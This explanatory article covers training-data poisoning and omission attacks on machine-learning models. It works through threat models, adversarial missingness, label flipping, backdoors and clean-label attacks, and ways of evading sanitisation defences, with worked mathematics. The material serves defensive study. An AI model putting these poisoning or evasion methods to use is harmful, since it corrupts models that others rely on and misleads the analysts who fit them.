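# Corrupted and selectively missing training data: how machine-learning models can be misled, and what protects them

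## What does it mean to corrupt or withhold training data?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from old emails, a credit model from past loans, and a chatbot from a large part of the public web. The modeller, the person or organisation that trains the model, usually gets at least some of these examples from others, such as hospitals, survey firms, sensor networks and websites. A dishonest supplier can steer what the model learns.

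An attacker can poison training data by inserting false examples or altering true ones. In an omission attack, the attacker passes on only true data but withholds some of it. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), poisoning research dates back to 2006, when the first known attack fooled a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Research on deliberate omission is more recent, and there is much less of it.

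### Four edits to a table

A training set is, in the simplest case, a table with N rows and d columns. Each row is a record (a patient, a loan, an email) and each column is something measured about it. Training means choosing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the average error over the table is as small as possible. If J(x; θ) stands for the error, or loss, on record x when the parameters are θ, the modeller looks for the θ that minimises

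(1/N) × [ J(x₁; θ) + J(x₂; θ) + … + J(x_N; θ) ]

Each record has its own term in the sum, so it pulls the parameters towards values that fit it well. The fitted model is the point where these pulls balance, so changing or removing a record moves it.

The smallest possible model has one parameter, a single guess at a number. With squared distance as the loss, the best guess is the mean. For the numbers 1 to 10 that is 5.5. An attacker has four edits to choose from, and all of them work on this tiny table:

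| Edit | Type of attack | Example | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a record | Poisoning | Add 1,000 | 95.9 |
| Alter a value | Poisoning | Turn 10 into 1,000 | 104.5 |
| Delete a record | Omission | Drop 9 and 10 | 4.5 |
| Mask an entry | Omission | Blank out 9 and 10 | 4.5, if the modeller skips blanks |

Deleting and masking are equivalent in a table with one column. In a table with more columns, deleting a record leaves no trace of it, while masking an entry leaves a visible gap and keeps the rest of the record intact.

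The real data limit what deletion can do. Deleting any two values leaves the mean between 4.5 and 6.5, and no number of deletions can take it outside the range 1 to 10. Altering one value can move the mean anywhere. Some of that difference arises because the mean is sensitive to extreme values. The median of the ten numbers is also 5.5, and it stays there if 10 becomes 1,000 but falls to 4.5 if 9 and 10 are deleted. Altering two values can still move the median further than deleting two, since changing 9 and 10 to zeros lowers it to 3.5.

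An attacker who can only withhold data from a large table can still produce an enormous number of true but partial data sets. In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues count 2^N ways to choose which rows to keep and 2^(N×d) ways to choose which individual entries to keep, where N is the number of rows and d is the number of columns.

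### Why an attacker would settle for omission

Withholding records gives an attacker less power than altering them, so it matters most where altering them isn't possible. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) bases its threat model on such a case. Sensors attach a digital signature to each reading, which is a code computed from the reading with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can produce a valid one for a forged or edited reading. A dishonest data provider who sits between the sensors and the modeller can therefore only conceal some of the readings.

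Each signature authenticates only one record, so signatures don't reveal whether other records have been deleted. If sensors produce 1,000 signed readings and an attacker deletes 200, the remaining 800 signatures are still valid, and the loss goes unnoticed unless somebody also kept count. Masking entries within a record is slightly harder than deleting the whole record. If one signature covers the whole record, blanking an entry invalidates it, so the attacker can mask entries only if each value is signed separately or the signing scheme permits redaction.

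Omissions are also harder to detect in an audit. An auditor who compares a data set with the hospital's originals will catch an altered blood pressure, but if some readings have been left out, the remaining ones will all match. A false value may also break a known rule, such as a prostate reading in a woman's record, while a blank breaks no such rule. Many defences against poisoning look for records that differ from the rest and remove them. Koyuncu and colleagues argue that these defences do not apply to omissions, because there is no false record to find.

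However, the 2023 threat model limits the attacker by capping the expected share of hidden entries, because modellers tend to reject tables with too many missing values. It also allows for an auditor with an independent source of data, who can check whether the fitted model is plausible.

NIST defines data poisoning as an adversary controlling part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". This definition covers only the first two rows of the table above.

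### What attackers want

Some attackers want to make a model perform worse overall. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on junk emails filled with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block real messages. Other attackers want only one or a few wrong predictions, such as a particular malicious file being classified as harmless, while the model otherwise works as before. A third aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. BadNets, the first demonstration of a backdoor, in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class.

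The fourth aim, and the one that matters most for omission, is a false scientific conclusion. An analyst may never use the model for prediction, but fit it only to estimate a quantity, such as the effect of a drug or the weight of one variable. The attacker wants that estimate to be wrong. In 2023, Koyuncu and colleagues aimed to make a real causal link disappear from the model an analyst would recover.

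Some of these aims are easier for a modeller to notice than others. General damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST points out. The other three can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, and an attacker who wants a false conclusion has good reason to avoid changing it.

In the security literature, an "availability attack" is usually an attempt to make a model useless, so that a working service is no longer available to its users. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses the term for poisoning that reduces a model's overall utility, and contrasts it with "integrity attacks", which implant targeted behaviour. Neither term refers to control over which data are available to the learner. An attacker can make a model useless without withholding any records, and a model trained with records withheld can still appear to work normally.

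### Why data go missing

A masked entry leaves a visible gap, but the gap rarely raises suspicion because ordinary data sets have many missing entries.

Statisticians classify missing data by its missingness mechanism, the rule (possibly random) that decides which entries are hidden. The standard classification dates from Donald Rubin's 1976 work, and van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a textbook account of it. Suppose a survey asks people for their age and income, and everyone gives an age but some incomes are blank.

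If a faulty tablet wiped the incomes from a random handful of interviews, they are missing completely at random (MCAR), because the chance of a gap is the same for everybody. If people under 30 skip the income question more often, but skipping is unrelated to earnings among people of the same age, the incomes are missing at random (MAR). Despite the name, these gaps follow a pattern, but it depends only on values the survey recorded. If high earners skip the question because they are high earners, and age does not account for it, the incomes are missing not at random (MNAR), because the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. An attacker who reads the incomes before deciding which ones to blank out can produce MNAR data on purpose.

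A modeller can often tell from the table whether gaps are MCAR, because completely random gaps should be unpredictable from the other columns. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables. In 91% of those columns, they could predict the gaps from the other attributes with an F1 score above 0.9 (the score combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). Some of this presumably reflects questionnaire design, since a child has no wage to report. A modeller who treated every patterned gap as suspicious would have to reject most census data.

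The observed data alone cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR. If 60 out of 100 forty-year-olds report incomes that average 30,000 and 40 leave the question blank, those 40 might also earn 30,000 on average, or they might earn 90,000. The modeller receives the same 60 figures and 40 blanks in either case.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved the general version. Any model of incomplete data splits into three factors:

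- how often each pattern of gaps occurs
- how the visible values are distributed within each pattern
- how the hidden values are distributed, given the visible ones and the pattern

The observed data provide evidence about only the first two factors. If an MNAR model fits, we can keep those two factors and replace the last with the MAR assumption that hidden values are distributed like those of anyone else with the same visible values, and the new model will fit the observed data exactly as well. A statistical test can still favour MNAR, but only if the analyst has already accepted a particular model of how the gaps arose.

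Settling the question requires information from outside the table. In *Trouble in the Tails?*, Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2018) linked the income supplement of the US Current Population Survey to administrative earnings records for 2005 to 2010, so they could see what many of the people who had not answered earned. Nonresponse was highest at both ends of the earnings range, and it remained related to earnings after they controlled for many other characteristics. The Census Bureau's method of filling the gaps had assumed MAR. Nonresponse had little effect on averages, but it explained between a third and a half of the difference between the survey's inequality measures and those from the administrative records.

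The problem has persisted. Researchers at the U.S. Census Bureau (2023) found that earnings still correlated with response after similar controls, and the Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2025) acknowledges that nonresponse has biased the survey's income and poverty estimates. The survey had MNAR gaps even though nobody was attacking it, and an analyst without the linked records could not have ruled out MAR.

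### How analysts handle gaps

Most training procedures cannot run on data with missing values, so the modeller has to deal with them first. For example, suppose four survey respondents are aged 25, 35, 45 and 55. The first three report incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, and the fourth leaves the income question blank.

Complete-case analysis drops the fourth person and reports a mean income of 30,000. Van Buuren notes in *Ad-hoc solutions* that many statistical packages do this by default. Under MCAR it gives unbiased estimates but discards data. It also means that masking one value deletes the whole record. Koyuncu and colleagues show that, with enough data, the effect is the same as training on the full table with each record weighted by its probability of being complete, so an attacker who sets those probabilities also sets the weights.

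Imputation keeps the record and fills the gap with an estimate. Mean imputation uses the column average, which is again 30,000. The attacker can influence this figure too, because it depends on which entries are still visible. Mean imputation also weakens relationships between columns. In van Buuren's example, a table of daily ozone readings with about a quarter missing, it cut the correlation between ozone and sunlight from 0.35 to 0.30. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the other columns. In the four-person survey, income rises by 10,000 for every ten years of age, so the filled-in value is 50,000. This can be right under MAR, but every filled-in point lies exactly on the fitted line, which makes relationships look stronger than they are. In the ozone example, the correlation rose to 0.39. Van Buuren calls regression imputation "probably the most dangerous" of the simple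 methods because its results look convincing.

MICE, short for multivariate imputation by chained equations, extends the idea to tables with gaps in several columns. It first puts a rough placeholder in every gap. Then it blanks one column's gaps again, fits a regression of that column on all the others, and fills the gaps with predictions plus some random noise. Doing this for each incomplete column in turn completes one cycle. Standard software runs 5 to 20 cycles, according to the tutorial *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, and then repeats the process to produce several completed tables. The analyst fits the model to each table, and the spread of the results reflects some of the uncertainty from the gaps. MICE usually assumes MAR, and *Missing Value Imputation of Wireless Sensor Data for Environmental Monitoring* warns of biased estimates when that assumption fails.

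In maximum likelihood estimation, the analyst chooses the parameters that make the visible entries most probable, without filling in the missing ones, so the fourth respondent contributes an age but no income. Under MAR, the probability of the visible data splits into one part that contains the model's parameters and another that contains the missingness mechanism. The analyst can ignore the second part as long as the two share no parameters. Under MNAR, the probability generally can't be split this way. The 2023 attack by Koyuncu and colleagues targets a modeller who uses maximum likelihood and assumes MAR.

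Now suppose the fourth respondent earns 90,000 and left the question blank because that income is high. The true mean is 45,000, but complete-case analysis and mean imputation give 30,000, and regression imputation gives 35,000. MICE and maximum likelihood can use only the same visible trend, and the visible entries give no sign that the missing value is 90,000. In adversarial missingness, an attacker who knows or guesses the modeller's method chooses which entries to leave blank in order to exploit it.

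## How are attacks on training data modelled?

Proving that a defence works, or comparing two attacks fairly, requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can do. A guarantee that holds under one threat model can fail under another. For training data, the threat model specifies which edits the attacker may make, how many (the budget), what the attacker knows about the learner, and whether the attacker chooses the edits before or after seeing the sample.

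### Knowledge and permitted edits

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries to the finished model. A grey-box attacker is in between and might know the architecture but not the data. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to measure the worst case.

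Work on adversarial missingness gives the attacker a lot of knowledge. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) assumes a white-box attacker who has the full table and knows the type of model and how the modeller handles missing values. The attacker in the 2023 paper by Koyuncu and colleagues also has the full table, but assumes only the modeller's general approach (maximum likelihood under MAR) and doesn't know the exact algorithm.

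The NIST taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they control, such as the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. Control of training data again means only inserting or modifying samples, for both generative and predictive models. The index of attacks lists data poisoning, clean-label poisoning (where the attacker can't choose the labels), targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning, but not withholding data. Masking entries could arguably count as modifying samples, since a record with a blank in it has been changed, but deleting whole records is neither inserting nor modifying.

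### Adding, removing and replacing records

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from corrupted data, does have a place for deletion. It describes an attack by how far the attacker can move the distribution D that the records come from. In additive contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a share 1 − η of the records come from D and the remaining share η come from any distribution E the attacker likes. The learner sees

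D′ = (1 − η)D + ηE

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, define subtractive contamination by swapping the roles of D and D′. The attacker removes a share η of the true distribution and the learner sees the rest, so

D = (1 − η)D′ + ηE

where E now describes the removed records. In replacement contamination, the attacker swaps a share η of the records for any others. D′ can then be any distribution within "total variation distance" η of D, which means that no event becomes more or less likely by more than η.

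Suppose half of a population would answer yes to a survey question, and η is 10%.

| Contamination | What the attacker does | Share of yes answers the learner may see |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Writes 10% of the final records | 45% to 55% |
| Subtractive | Removes 10% of the records | 44.4% to 55.6% |
| Replacement | Swaps 10% of the records | 40% to 60% |

Deletion does slightly more damage than insertion here, because removing ten yes answers from 100 records leaves 40 out of 90. The comparison changes for rare answers, because only insertion can add an answer that nobody gave. Deletion can multiply the frequency of an existing answer by at most 1/(1 − η), or about 1.11, but it can erase any answer that fewer than 10% of people gave.

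Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, fit all these models into one framework by giving each edit a weight. A function ρ(x, y) sets the weight of turning record x into record y, and the average weight over the sample may not exceed 1. In replacement contamination, every change has weight 1/η. With η = 5% and 1,000 records, each change has weight 20 and the total may not exceed 1,000, so the attacker can make 50 changes. In subtractive contamination, turning a record into a special "removed" symbol also has weight 1/η, and every other edit is ruled out by an infinite weight. Other choices of ρ give other threat models, such as agnostic noise, where only changes to a record's label have finite weight.

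Learning theory has two more models of this kind. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, records arrive one at a time. Each is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the attacker supplies any record, knowing the earlier records but not the later ones. In nasty noise, which robust statistics calls strong contamination, the attacker sees the whole sample and then replaces a share η of its records, chosen freely. A nasty-noise attacker can therefore remove the most informative true records, as in an omission attack, while a malicious-noise attacker can't, because chance decides which records that attacker writes.

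### Does it help to see the data first?

An adaptive attacker sees the sample before acting. An oblivious attacker, like Huber's, has to corrupt the distribution before anyone draws the sample. A hospital is adaptive if it reads its patient files before deciding which ones to pass on, and oblivious if it follows a rule fixed in advance, such as never reporting patients over 80.

Blanc and colleagues give a simple example of why it matters whether an attacker sees the data before corrupting it. An algorithm takes a long series of fair coin flips and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker can bias the coin slightly, but the algorithm will still accept only about 1% of the time. An adaptive attacker can count the heads and make the algorithm accept by changing at most 50 flips. An adaptive attacker who can only delete flips can always do the same by removing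 at most 99 heads.

Nobody would use this algorithm in practice, so the example doesn't show whether a sensible learner can avoid the problem. In work first released in 2021, Blanc and colleagues asked whether every algorithm has a counterpart that performs about as well against the adaptive attacker as the original does against the oblivious one. They proved that every algorithm does under additive contamination. They also proved that statistical-query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data and never look at single records, achieve this without modification. They left subtractive contamination open and named it as a significant next step.

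Blanc and Valiant settled that case, along with every other type of edit that a price function can describe. Their method is subsampling. If the original algorithm needs n records, the modeller collects a larger set of m records, which the attacker may corrupt, and runs the algorithm on n of them drawn at random. The attacker can't predict which records the algorithm will use, so fine adjustments like the one to the number of heads no longer work.

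The proof matches each adaptive attacker with a random mixture of oblivious attackers, because one oblivious attacker isn't always enough. Suppose the attacker may change half of a series of fair coin flips. An adaptive attacker can check which side came up more often and turn every flip to that side, so the learner sees either all heads or all tails, each half the time. No single biased coin produces this result, but picking at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin does, and an oblivious attacker is allowed to use either coin. Blanc and Valiant proved that, after subsampling, a random mixture of oblivious attackers can always imitate the adaptive attacker to within a chosen error δ. At least one attacker in the mixture must then do about as well as the adaptive one.

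Their bound on m grows as n⁴(ln k)²/δ⁴, where k is the largest number of options the attacker has for any one record. For deletion k is 2, because the attacker either keeps a record or removes it, so the bound doesn't depend on how many values a record could take. The same framework should cover entry masking if one budget applies to the whole table. A record with d columns has 2^d possible masks, so the bound would grow with d².

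The bound is far too large to use for choosing a sample size. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about half a trillion records, before an unspecified constant factor. Much smaller samples may be enough in practice, but Blanc and Valiant also showed that some tasks need a lot of extra data. One is estimating how many different values a source can produce when all are equally likely. A natural approach is to count repeats. A thousand draws from 10,000 values contain about 50 repeats, and an adaptive attacker who may delete 10% of the draws can remove all of them, which makes the number of possible values seem much larger than it is. An oblivious attacker can't know which values will repeat. The task needs roughly as many samples as there are possible values against an adaptive attacker, but only about the square root of that number against an oblivious one.

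Keeping a data set secret from the attacker therefore gives limited protection, at least when the modeller can collect much more data. There is an exception for additive contamination when records can take infinitely many values. Blanc and Valiant cite a 2025 result describing a task that a modeller can solve with a finite sample against an oblivious attacker but not against an adaptive one. Deletion avoids this problem because k stays at 2.

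### Two models made for missing data

The models so far mostly treat a record as either clean or corrupted, but real tables often have gaps in only some of a record's columns. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who inspects the whole table and may erase up to a share η of the entries in each column, including the one the modeller wants to predict. In a second model, the attacker has the same limit but replaces entries with false values, and the modeller doesn't know which ones.

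The attacker's budget is set per column because an attacker with a single budget for the whole table could use it all on the one column that matters. The budgets still add up across a row. With 50 columns and η = 2%, an attacker can blank out one entry in every record, which leaves no complete records for complete-case analysis to use.

Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, define a milder model called realisable contamination. In the simplest case, the data have one column, and a random share ε of the records goes to the attacker, who may hide them by any rule, including one that depends on the hidden values. The rest are missing completely at random (MCAR), each visible with probability q. "Realisable" means that hiding true values could have produced the data. In what they call arbitrary contamination, the share ε can also contain false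 values.

If the attacker reveals a record with value z with probability r(z), the overall chance of seeing such a record is

q(1 − ε) + ε × r(z)

This is also the observed density at z divided by the true density, as long as the hidden records still count towards the total. Since r(z) lies between 0 and 1, the ratio lies between q(1 − ε) and q(1 − ε) + ε. Conversely, if the ratio stays within these limits everywhere, some rule r(z) would have produced the data. Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) use the same characterisation in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* for records that have many columns and are either fully visible or fully hidden.

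The limits change if the modeller looks only at the visible records. If q = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ratio lies between 0.9 and 1. The visible share of all records also lies between 0.9 and 1, and dividing by it gives a ratio among visible records between 0.9 and 1/0.9, or about 1.11. For example, an attacker can lower the top 1% of earners to 0.90% of the visible records by hiding a tenth of them, or raise them to 1.11% by hiding a tenth of everyone else.

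Subtractive contamination with η = 10% has the same upper limit of 1.11, but its lower limit is zero because the attacker can choose any tenth of the records, and so can delete the whole top 1%. In realisable contamination the tenth is random, so about nine in ten top earners stay visible whatever the attacker does. That randomness is a questionable assumption for a hospital or website that controls all of its own records. If a supplier can make one kind of record disappear completely, the realisable model fits only with ε = 1 or q = 0, and the ratio among visible records then has no useful limits.

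The model fits gaps better when they come from many people's separate decisions. Ma and colleagues apply it to the income survey that Bollinger and colleagues linked to earnings records. At every income level, between 60% and 85% of people responded. This matches ε = 0.25 and q = 0.8, as if three-quarters of people answered with probability 0.8 regardless of income and the other quarter followed some unknown rule. An income level's share of the visible records could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.42 times its true share.

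### The attacker's optimisation problem

Within these limits the attacker still has to find a good attack. The attacker wants the modeller to end up with particular parameters but can choose only the data, and the modeller then fits the parameters to it. Let φ stand for the attacker's choices, L(θ, φ) for the modeller's average loss on the resulting data, and A(θ) for the distance between the fitted parameters and the ones the attacker wants. The bilevel problem is

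choose φ to minimise A(θ̂(φ)) + λ × C(φ),

where θ̂(φ) is the θ that minimises L(θ, φ)

C(φ) is the size of the attack, such as the share of hidden entries, and λ sets how strongly the attacker prefers a small attack. A fixed limit on C(φ) can replace this penalty.

In poisoning, φ contains the values of the false records. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks of this form that simply maximise the model's error. In entry masking, φ is a table of ones and zeros that marks each entry as visible or hidden. The attacker also needs a target that an auditor would find plausible. In the 2023 attack by Koyuncu and colleagues, the attacker considers only models that lack the causal link in question and finds the one closest to the truth, then looks for a pattern of hidden entries that leads the modeller to it.

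Trying every mask is impractical, because the attacker would have to refit the model for each of the 2^(N×d) possibilities. A table with 10 rows and 3 columns already has about a billion masks. With 100 rows and 5 columns, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to hide just ten entries. The attacker can't improve a mask in tiny steps either, because each entry is either hidden or visible. Poisoning is easier in this respect, since an attacker can change a false value from 10 to 10.1 and check whether the model changes in the intended direction.

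Koyuncu and colleagues got round this in 2024 by having the attacker choose probabilities instead of a mask. A small neural network takes in a record and gives the probability of each pattern of gaps, and φ now stands for the network's parameters. Under complete-case analysis, the modeller's loss is approximately

L(θ, φ) = (1/N) × [ p(x₁; φ) J(x₁; θ) + … + p(x_N; φ) J(x_N; θ) ]

where p(x; φ) is the probability that record x stays complete. This sum has only N terms and changes smoothly with φ. For imputation the sum has up to N × 2^d terms, which is manageable if the attacker masks only one or two columns. After settling on φ, the attacker draws an actual mask at random from the probabilities. The approximation comes from the limit of a very large table, so the result can miss its target in a small one.

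### The gradient through the learner's optimum

To improve φ step by step, the attacker needs to know how the fitted parameters respond to a small change in it. Refitting the model for every trial change would be slow, but implicit differentiation gives the answer from a single fit. At the modeller's optimum, the slope of the loss is zero:

∂L/∂θ = 0 at θ = θ̂(φ)

This stays true as φ changes, because the modeller always fits the model to the data received. Differentiating both sides with respect to φ gives

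H × dθ̂/dφ + B = 0, and so dθ̂/dφ = −H⁻¹B

Here H = ∂²L/∂θ² is the curvature of the loss, and B = ∂²L/∂θ∂φ is the rate at which its slope changes with φ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's whole objective is

λ × ∂C/∂φ + (dθ̂/dφ)ᵀ × ∂A/∂θ

The attacker takes a small step against this gradient, refits the model and repeats.

The formula can be tested on the mean of the numbers 1 to 10. Each number has a weight of 1, and the loss is half the weighted sum of squared distances from θ. H is then the total weight, 10. For the weight on the number 10, B is 5.5 − 10 = −4.5, so dθ̂/dφ is 0.45. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.9 should therefore lower the mean by 0.045, and the true figure is 0.0455. Deleting the number lowers the mean by 0.5, while the gradient predicts 0.45, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient as the weight falls. If the attacker alters the value 10 instead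 of its weight, the same formula gives a change of 0.1 in the mean for each unit of change in the value. The attacker can raise the value without limit but can't lower the weight below zero.

The derivation requires a smooth loss and an invertible H. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is small for a regression with ten variables. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries and the attacker has to approximate. The attacker also needs a smooth formula for how the modeller handles missing values. Koyuncu and colleagues derived formulas for complete-case analysis, mean imputation and regression imputation, but not for multiple imputation, nearest-neighbour imputation or generative models.

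## How does false training data mislead a classifier, and what stops it?

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as junk and legitimate mail. An attacker who can falsify those examples may change the labels, the inputs or both. That choice affects how many false records the attacker needs and what the modeller could notice.

### Flipping labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes some labels and leaves the inputs alone. Flipping labels at random requires no knowledge of the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested random flipping on MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing in the same format. They took 8,000 training images from each, gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of them a random wrong label, and tested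 the trained models on 2,000 clean images. On the digits, 20% wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90% to 83%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94%. With one random seed and 2,000 test images, a drop that small could be chance.

Random label flips do little harm because the correct label remains the most common. If a fifth of the sevens get random wrong labels, 80% are still labeled "seven" and each wrong digit gets only about 2%. A model with enough data would still classify them as sevens. Logistic regression is probably affected more because, for each digit, it has 785 adjustable numbers and only about 800 images to fit them to, so it fits some of the wrong labels.

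An attacker needs far fewer flips when they are concentrated in one class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training set, made a vehicle classifier call 95.7% of trucks cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most three points if the other classes don't suffer. But the flips changed only about one in six truck labels. If the classifier simply learned the majority label, the effect should have been much weaker, so the result may depend on how this particular model treats rare classes.

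*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which removes training records that lower the classifier's accuracy. This suits randomly flipped labels, but it would be unlikely to reject the 48 truck labels, because accuracy didn't fall. A modeller could instead try to work out how much label tampering a single prediction can withstand. For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact amount is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper gives ways to compute a lower and an upper bound.

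### Choosing the most harmful points

An attacker who can also write the inputs has more options. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that crafted training points could raise the test error of support vector machines, a widely used family of classifiers. The attacker starts from an ordinary point and moves it step by step, using the gradient to find the direction that most increases the retrained model's error. The attacker needs to know the type of model and have its training data or similar data.

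A toy spam filter shows how much the placement of false data matters. Suppose the filter gives each email a single score. A hundred legitimate emails average 0, a hundred junk emails average 10, and the filter puts its cutoff halfway, at 5. An attacker adds three emails labelled legitimate, each with a score of 1,000. The legitimate average rises to 29.1 and the cutoff to 19.6, so nearly all junk gets through.

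The obvious defence is data sanitisation, or outlier removal, in which the modeller discards every email whose score is more than 8 away from the median of its class. The furthest the attacker can then move the cutoff is to 5.12, with three emails that score 8.

Distance from the centre is a much weaker test for poisoned data when there are many features. Suppose each email has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Small deviations add up, so an ordinary email lies about 100 units from the centre (the square root of 10,000). An attacker can place a poisoned email at the same distance, but entirely in the direction that serves the attack. It passes a distance filter even though it is 100 standard deviations out in that direction. If 3% of a class is poisoned this way, the class average moves by three standard deviations.

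Spectral filtering can detect this attack by finding the direction in which the data vary most and removing the records furthest along it. It is usually applied to the features that a neural network has learned. In the example, the variance in the poisoned direction is almost 300 times that in any other, so the poisoned records are easy to detect.

Attackers can plan for these filters too. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks that got past detectors based on nearest neighbours, on training loss and on singular-value decomposition, the calculation behind spectral filtering. Poisoned points placed close together, for example, don't look isolated to a nearest-neighbour detector. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review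 classifier from 12% to 29%. They also found that many earlier attacks failed against the same detectors. A defence may therefore do much worse against attackers who plan for it than against those who don't.

### Poison with the right label

Someone checking the training data carefully could find signs of all the attacks described so far, such as a truck labelled as a car or a strange email among the legitimate ones. Clean-label attacks keep the labels correct. For example, an attacker who wants a classifier to call one particular photo of a bird a dog takes ordinary photos of dogs, changes their pixels slightly and leaves the label "dog" in place.

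In a neural network, all layers except the last turn a photo into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer separates the classes using those features. In an attack called feature collision, the attacker looks for the pixel changes δ that

minimise ‖f(b + δ) − f(t)‖, with no pixel changing by more than ε

where b is a photo of a dog, t is the bird photo and f computes the features. The result still looks like a dog to a person but has nearly the same features as the bird. To get this "dog" right, the last layer has to extend the dog region to that part of the feature space, and the bird photo then falls inside it. The attacker never touches the bird photo.

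A poison's features rarely match the target's exactly, so the last layer can sometimes separate the two. The bullseye polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons. A linear last layer assigns each class a convex region, so if it classifies all the surrounding poisons as dogs, it also classifies any point between them, including the target, as a dog. Both attacks require the attacker to know which feature extractor the modeller will reuse.

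If the modeller trains the whole network from scratch, the features keep changing, so the attacker has no fixed features to aim for. Gradient matching instead chooses poisons whose gradient points the same way as the gradient from the bird photo labelled "dog". Each training step on the poisons then changes the parameters roughly as training on the mislabelled bird would. The attacker needs to know the network's architecture and the training procedure, but not the final parameters.

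Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran all three attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They used 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, and 20 target photos for each setting. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded against 15% to 35% of the targets, bullseye polytope against 95% to 100% and gradient matching against 75% to 100%. Success depended partly on how much the attacker could change each pixel. The limit ranged from 8 to 22 steps on a scale of 255.

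One percent is a large share for an attacker to control in a data set from the open web. Han and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images, by buying expired domains. That is about 40,000 images, but only a hundredth of the share used in these tests.

### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates don't show how much results vary between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make a classifier mislabel each of 100 test photos of planes as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight runs, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

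The modeller can partly predict which photos are vulnerable without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs (passes over the data) and recorded how often the models classified each test photo correctly. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane photos classified correctly most consistently, and 94% of the time on the 50 classified correctly least consistently. A photo that models get right at every stage of training probably lies far from the boundary between classes, so the poison has to move the boundary further. The finished model's confidence could not replace this measure, since in one comparison models were slightly more confident about the photos that turned out to be easier to poison.

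Some of those successes may have needed no poison. For 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of photo and false class, the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues removed these from a later analysis, but if they left them in this one, the gap they reported is exaggerated. However, the gap was also large when they reused a fixed feature extractor and kept only photos that every clean model ended up classifying correctly. In that test, feature collision succeeded against 1% of the hard targets and 28% of the easy ones, and bullseye polytope against 50% and 95%.

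The measure is less useful for photos between the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen photos of planes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for bullseye polytope. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, it didn't predict success consistently.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets. That figure is right if the attacker needs one specific photo misclassified. Raising the poisoned share of the training set from 1% to 5% lifted success on hard targets only from 64% to 73%. An attacker who will accept any misclassified plane can pick an easy one, so even the average success rate understates that attacker's chances. In a test on dog photos, attacks on easy targets succeeded 66% of the time with only 0.1% of the training set poisoned, or about 50 images.

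### Cleaning out correctly labelled poison

Inspecting the photos by eye doesn't solve the problem. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned photos that had altered pixels but correct labels.

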